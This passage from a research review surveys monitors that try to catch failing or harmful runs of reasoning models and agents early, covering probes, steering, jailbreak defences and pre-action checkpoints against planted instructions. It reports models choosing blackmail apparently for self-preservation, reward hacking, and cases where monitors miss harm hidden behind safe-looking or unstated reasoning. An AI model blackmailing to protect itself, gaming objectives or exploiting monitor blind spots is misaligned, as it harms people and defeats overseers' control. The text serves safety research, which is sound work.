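Both the choice of run and the choice of step seem to matter. When VoS could correct almost every run, still at the steps it scored highest, its gain shrank in 9 of the 12 settings, which is good evidence that choosing runs contributes. The evidence about steps is less direct. Gemma scored 69.0 percent on AppWorld without correction. With correction after the run, it scored 73.4 percent using VoS and 69.3 percent using a version trained to predict failure instead of benefit. With correction during the run, the two versions differed by only 1.1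 points. Changing what the model predicts affects the choice of both run and step, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

In failed runs that a correction could rescue, the first step that a judge considered wrong was typically in the last third of the run, but corrections helped most in the middle. This fits the idea that intervening before the apparent error can be worthwhile.

The results do not suggest that each run has a single tipping point. If it did, the best step to intervene should have been similar for all four kinds of correction, but the rankings of steps within a run barely correlated between kinds (0.02 to 0.19). Noise may explain part of this, because the number of endings suggests that the researchers tried each combination of run, step and correction only once.

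### Intervening at uncertain steps

Other methods can intervene in any run, but only at steps where the model is uncertain. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, checked the entropy of the first token of each reasoning step. When it was high, they had the model write its normal continuation and alternatives that began with words encouraging it to move forward or summarise. They kept the version that scored best on a combination of the model's confidence and how much its predictions changed between layers.

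For Qwen3-8B, the averages over six benchmarks were:

| When they offered alternatives | Accuracy | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.5% | 100% |
| At every step | 75.4% | 48% |
| At steps with high entropy | 75.8% | 50% |

The main benefit was reasoning half as long. Timing interventions by entropy raised average accuracy by 0.4 points over intervening at every step, though it did slightly worse on two of the six benchmarks. The averages don't include a comparison with equally frequent interventions at random steps, so the difference might come from intervening less often rather than from the timing.

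Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, also used entropy, but steered the model's activations. They collected uncertain transitions between steps in solutions to 200 problems and generated 32 possible next steps for each transition. Another language model judged which steps made progress. They used the difference between the activations of useful and unhelpful steps as the steering direction for each situation, and grouped similar situations.

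During a new run, the method acts only when entropy is above the cutoff for the top 20 percent of transitions in the sample. It finds the most similar group of situations, picks one of that group's directions at random, and steers the model in that direction until the next step ends. It steers more strongly when entropy is higher.

On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 67.6 to 71.0 percent. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 75.2 to 81.9 percent. This larger gain is useful only if someone can identify a correct answer among the four.

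Removing any part of the method made the results worse. The largest drop came when the method no longer matched the direction to the situation, which cut the share of problems solved within four attempts by up to 5 percent in relative terms. Removing the entropy rule, which sets the timing, did less harm, so timing helped but mattered less than choosing the right direction for the situation.

### Hard problems and bad runs

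An alarm's usefulness also depends on why the run is failing. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 100 failing runs, and each gets a fresh attempt. About two will succeed if the model solves those problems 2 percent of the time, compared with about 70 if it solves them 70 percent of the time, even though the monitor could have the same AUC in both cases.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes this argument about agents that write software. It recommends measuring the AUC between runs on the same task, as Bulut did for reasoning, and judging an alarm by whether the resulting action fixes the failure. The comparison should also give each agent the same number of attempts, because an agent that retries after each alarm may do better simply by having more chances to succeed.

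Stopping a run that seems likely to fail can save computation even if the next attempt also fails. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that the FailFast–RestartSmart method used 14.6 to 20.4 percent fewer tokens by restarting unpromising runs, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task, which makes it harder for the monitor to rely on task difficulty alone.

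Researchers could measure the value of choosing which runs to correct separately from the value of choosing when to correct them. They would fix the number of corrections and compare four policies: using the monitor to choose both the runs and the moments, choosing both at random, and the two policies that use the monitor for one choice and chance for the other. The 82,000 endings that Li and colleagues generated already contain most of the data for this test, because they show what would have happened at nearly every step of every run.

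## Can a warning come early enough to stop unsafe outcomes?

A warning can come early enough to stop many harmful replies and actions, mainly because software can hold them back until a monitor has checked them. There is much less evidence that a warning can show when a model is about to turn towards harm. Many early signals mostly reflect the request or the documents given to the model, which an overseer can often judge without following the reasoning.

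Harmful outcomes are also harder to study than wrong answers. They are rare in ordinary use, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. A harmful reply can seldom be reduced to a short answer such as "5 percent loss", so researchers can't force the model to answer partway through its reasoning. They have to generate a complete reply from each point in the reasoning they want to test and judge whether it is harmful.

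### Predicting a harmful reply from unfinished reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model reply from there, and used an automated judge to label the reply as safe (a refusal) or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the reasoning so far.

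Because up to three quarters of the replies were unsafe, they scored how well each method found the safe ones. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" predictions that are right with the share of safe replies that the method finds. For a 7-billion-parameter model with short reasoning, the scores out of 100 were:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Guessing in proportion to the share of safe replies | 27.0 |
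| Text classifier trained for this task | 43.6 |
| Harmfulness classifier applied to the reasoning | 51.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52.1 |
| Probe on the activations | 69.1 |

In a smaller test with 60 examples, seven graduate students also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied labelled examples beforehand did worse than those who had not.

The probe's score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction takes about half the reasoning. But a score of 50 is already well above guessing, so much of the signal comes from the request. Chan and colleagues also generated only one reply from each point where they cut off the reasoning. A change of label between neighbouring sentences could therefore be chance, so the data can't locate forking points.

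An F1 score does not give a false-alarm rate. Suppose 25 of 100 replies are safe refusals, and the probe labels 25 replies as safe but is right about only 17 of them. Its F1 score for safe replies is 68, and it has missed 8 of the 75 unsafe replies and raised false alarms on 8 of the 25 refusals. Every request in the experiment was harmful, so the results also don't show how often the probe would interrupt ordinary work.

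*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Probes that used a single token had an average AUC of 0.72 for harmful replies. Probes that combined all the tokens so far, by keeping the highest value of each internal feature, averaged 0.925. Language models that read only the reasoning text scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

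The single-token readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. These swings continued through the whole text, so they were not a sign of an approaching shift, though they could be mistaken for flickering. Using a running maximum removes most of the swings but can create a false sign of critical slowing down. The maximum changes less often as the text grows, so its autocorrelation can be high even if the model is nowhere near a shift.

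Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on statistics of the probe's readings over time, including their variance and autocorrelation. For harmful replies, the most useful statistics described the level at which the readings ended up, and accuracy improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. Volatility mattered more for predicting wrong answers in mathematics, but there the classifier was almost as accurate with the first 5 percent of the reasoning as with all of it. An overseer would therefore learn early that a mathematics run was likely to fail, but not when it would go wrong.

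The hardest cases to catch were those in which safe-looking reasoning led to a harmful reply. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the plain probe and the second classifier each caught only about 40 percent of them.

### Danger in the request and danger in the run

Some methods give a warning before the model has written more than one token. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's activations from the prompt alone help identify harmful requests. *ForeSight* (2026) aims to predict whether the whole reply will be harmful from the activations after its first token. These methods leave as much time as possible to intervene, but they cannot detect a change that happens later. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* acknowledges that it would miss harm that becomes clear only through extended reasoning.

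Researchers could separate the effects of the run from those of the request by applying Bulut's check and comparing different replies to the same request. *AERIC* (2026) takes a similar approach to monitoring conversations that drift towards harm while still sounding supportive. It looks for departures from how the model's activations develop in safe replies to the same kind of prompt.

The best time to check for warning signs may also differ between models. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) examines reward hacking, in which a model meets its objective as literally stated but defeats the purpose. The researchers trained some copies of three models on examples of reward hacking and others on ordinary instructions, then trained a monitor to tell the two groups apart by their activations. In Llama, the signal was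 strongest early in the reasoning and then faded. In Qwen, it grew towards the end, and in Falcon, the timing depended on how much of the training data contained reward hacking.

These patterns were similar for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens, so an overseer could perhaps learn a suitable window for each model. However, the monitor learned to recognise which training a model had received, so its score could rise where the effects of that training were easier to detect, even if the model had settled on its behaviour earlier.

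### Alarms while the model writes its reply

Detection becomes easier once the reply itself is available. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared monitors on replies from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as it wrote them:

| Monitor | Harmful replies caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, which reads the text | 94.8% | 3.4% of the reply | 5.8% |
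| Another language model trained to read the text | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Probe with a rolling window | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Probe on the latest token | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |

The two text monitors judged complete replies almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.996 and 0.995, but one caught far fewer harmful replies while they were being written. The alarm positions exclude replies that a monitor missed. An alarm 3.4 percent of the way through a reply may also depend largely on the request. Guan and colleagues did not determine whether the alarms came before the harmful content.

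The best text monitor here beat the probes, unlike in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. One likely reason is that it could read the reply, whereas the earlier text monitors had to infer it from the reasoning. The probes still took far less compute to run.

### Resampling a decision to blackmail

Resampling can show which parts of the reasoning lead to a harmful decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, the study took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence.

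Removing a sentence once is not enough to measure its effect, because the model may express the same idea later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, and compared the outcomes. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

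A statement about self-preservation might help a monitor predict blackmail, since a sentence can reflect a decision without causing it. But deleting that sentence would probably not prevent the blackmail. An overseer trying to prevent it would do better to intervene where the model forms its plan.

The wording of an intervention also mattered. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives at the five most influential points in each chain of thought. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or other runs had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point, and that the researchers selected for their meaning, worked much better, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail.

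The text immediately after an inserted sentence was a poor guide to whether the insertion had succeeded. The plan shifted in that text in 64.7 percent of cases with handwritten sentences and 67.4 percent with the model's own, but the two kinds had very different effects on the final outcome. An overseer who checked only the next few lines would often think a handwritten correction had worked.

The experiment does not provide a live monitor. The researchers already knew that each chain of thought ended in blackmail, and they needed thousands of continuations to find the influential sentences.

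### What the visible reasoning can hide

An overseer who reads only the text may also misjudge how much time is left to intervene. When Li and colleagues compared text with activations, they found that models often kept writing after their internal answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of these late steps with text from elsewhere barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps lowered it more. A correction inserted among the late steps might therefore have little effect, even if the text still sounds undecided.

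Language models that saw only the text did not recognise this pattern reliably. Three of them assigned 82 percent of the inspected cases to a different category, in which the model settles on its answer too early. The study used only reasoning benchmarks, so it does not show whether models settle on harmful actions equally early.

A model's visible reasoning can look more or less dangerous than its final reply. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes cases in which a model explores dangerous details and then refuses, and others in which the reasoning looks harmless but the reply is harmful. A monitor that treats every dangerous thought as a failure would interrupt the first kind and miss the second. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels individual sentences, which could help researchers find where reasoning turns from caution to carrying out a harmful request.

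An influence that the model never mentions may not produce a turning point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the reasoning up to each sentence in turn, and had the model continue 100 times from that point. The share of runs that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they kept more sentences, rather than jumping at one sentence. A monitor that looks for abrupt changes could therefore miss this kind of influence.

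Some models reason by passing activations from one step to the next instead of writing text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) found that such a model could reason towards a bad goal while producing acceptable output, and that the signal of that goal was concentrated in the early steps. The model was a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and the experiment tested detection but not intervention.

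### Is early intervention better than intervention throughout?

The most direct evidence comes from *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SafeThink, scores each reasoning step with a safety classifier. If the score is too low, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and generates a new one. Ghosal and colleagues tested it on six models that process images and text, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's safety training).

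| Method | Successful jailbreaks | Accuracy on visual mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| A fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

The researchers then allowed SafeThink to act only during the first few steps. In three models, each tested on a different set of jailbreaks, most of the benefit came within the first three steps, and later interventions added little.

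The results do not show that early intervention beats late intervention, because no condition started late. The scoring would also have disadvantaged a late intervention. Ghosal and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either the reasoning or the reply contained harmful content, so a model that reasoned dangerously and then refused still counted as jailbroken. As in the experiment that used misleading prompts to push models towards false beliefs, the danger came from outside the model. It was present from the first step, which makes an early response unusually likely to work.

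SafeThink's fixed phrase succeeded, while handwritten sentences had only a weak effect on blackmail. This may be because SafeThink could intervene repeatedly and checked the new steps before continuing. The researchers had also chosen the phrase by testing candidates on examples from the same sets of jailbreaks. Without the phrase, even the safest of up to 20 new steps usually fell below the safety threshold. An overseer can therefore rely on the model's own alternatives only if the model has a reasonable chance of producing a safe one.

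An overseer can also wait until the reply is complete, if nobody has seen it yet. Guan and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training through later training on harmless data. Replacing flagged replies with a refusal reduced successful jailbreaks from 50.0 to 4.2 percent but raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 10.8 to 12.4 percent. Asking the model to rewrite the flagged replies was equally effective. In a differently protected version of the model, steering more strongly after an alarm was unreliable and sometimes made jailbreaks more successful.

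Blocking needs no lead time because the monitor checks a finished reply. But users have to wait for the complete text, and a blocked reply wastes the computation used to generate it.

### Checking before an agent acts

When an agent can send emails, delete files or spend money, the last chance to prevent harm comes just before each action. At that point the agent has requested the action, and the software can still block it. Blocking it doesn't require knowing when the agent's reasoning settled on the action or how to redirect that reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that the model only propose actions, and that a system outside the model authorise them and record which rule allowed each one.

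Earlier warnings can look much better than they are. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied agents that read emails and other documents containing planted instructions. A probe trained to separate harmful actions from everything else raised these alarms before the action:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Flagged early |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed the planted instructions | 141 | 141 |
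| The agent ignored them | 99 | 99 |
| There were no planted instructions | 40 | 18 |

The probe caught every harmful action, but it had mainly learned to recognise the planted instructions. Sinha then trained a new probe on only the cases that contained them, to predict which agents would obey. Its AUC was 0.853, while a simple classifier based on the words in the text scored 0.855. The model scored only 0.615 when asked to predict its own behaviour.

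The new probe's signal did not grow as the action approached, with an AUC of 0.878 two steps before and 0.871 one step before. Sinha ran each case only once, at temperature 0, so the test could show which situations led to harm but not whether a particular run was nearing a point where it could go either way. The AUC fell to 0.572 when the planted instructions followed different templates.

By contrast, a rule that compared the proposed action with a list of unsafe tools caught every harmful case. The experiment defined harm by the same list, so this result was almost certain. In practice, an agent can also do damage with a permitted tool, such as by sending an ordinary email to the wrong person, and actions that each seem acceptable can be harmful together. A warning signal would be most valuable in such cases. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes reading the agent's activations at the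 checkpoint and using them to decide whether to allow the action, send it for review or block it.

Advance notice is less important, because the software can pause the agent while someone reviews the action. It would help when a delay is dangerous, or when earlier actions in the same run have irreversible effects.

Researchers should test a signal with the checkpoint already in place, and count how many more harmful actions it stops for a given number of interruptions to harmless runs. Suppose the checkpoint stops 90 of 100 harmful actions and the signal flags 80 of them. If the signal flags the same share of the 10 that the checkpoint misses, it can stop 8 more. If all 80 are among the 90 that the checkpoint already stops, the signal stops no additional harmful actions.
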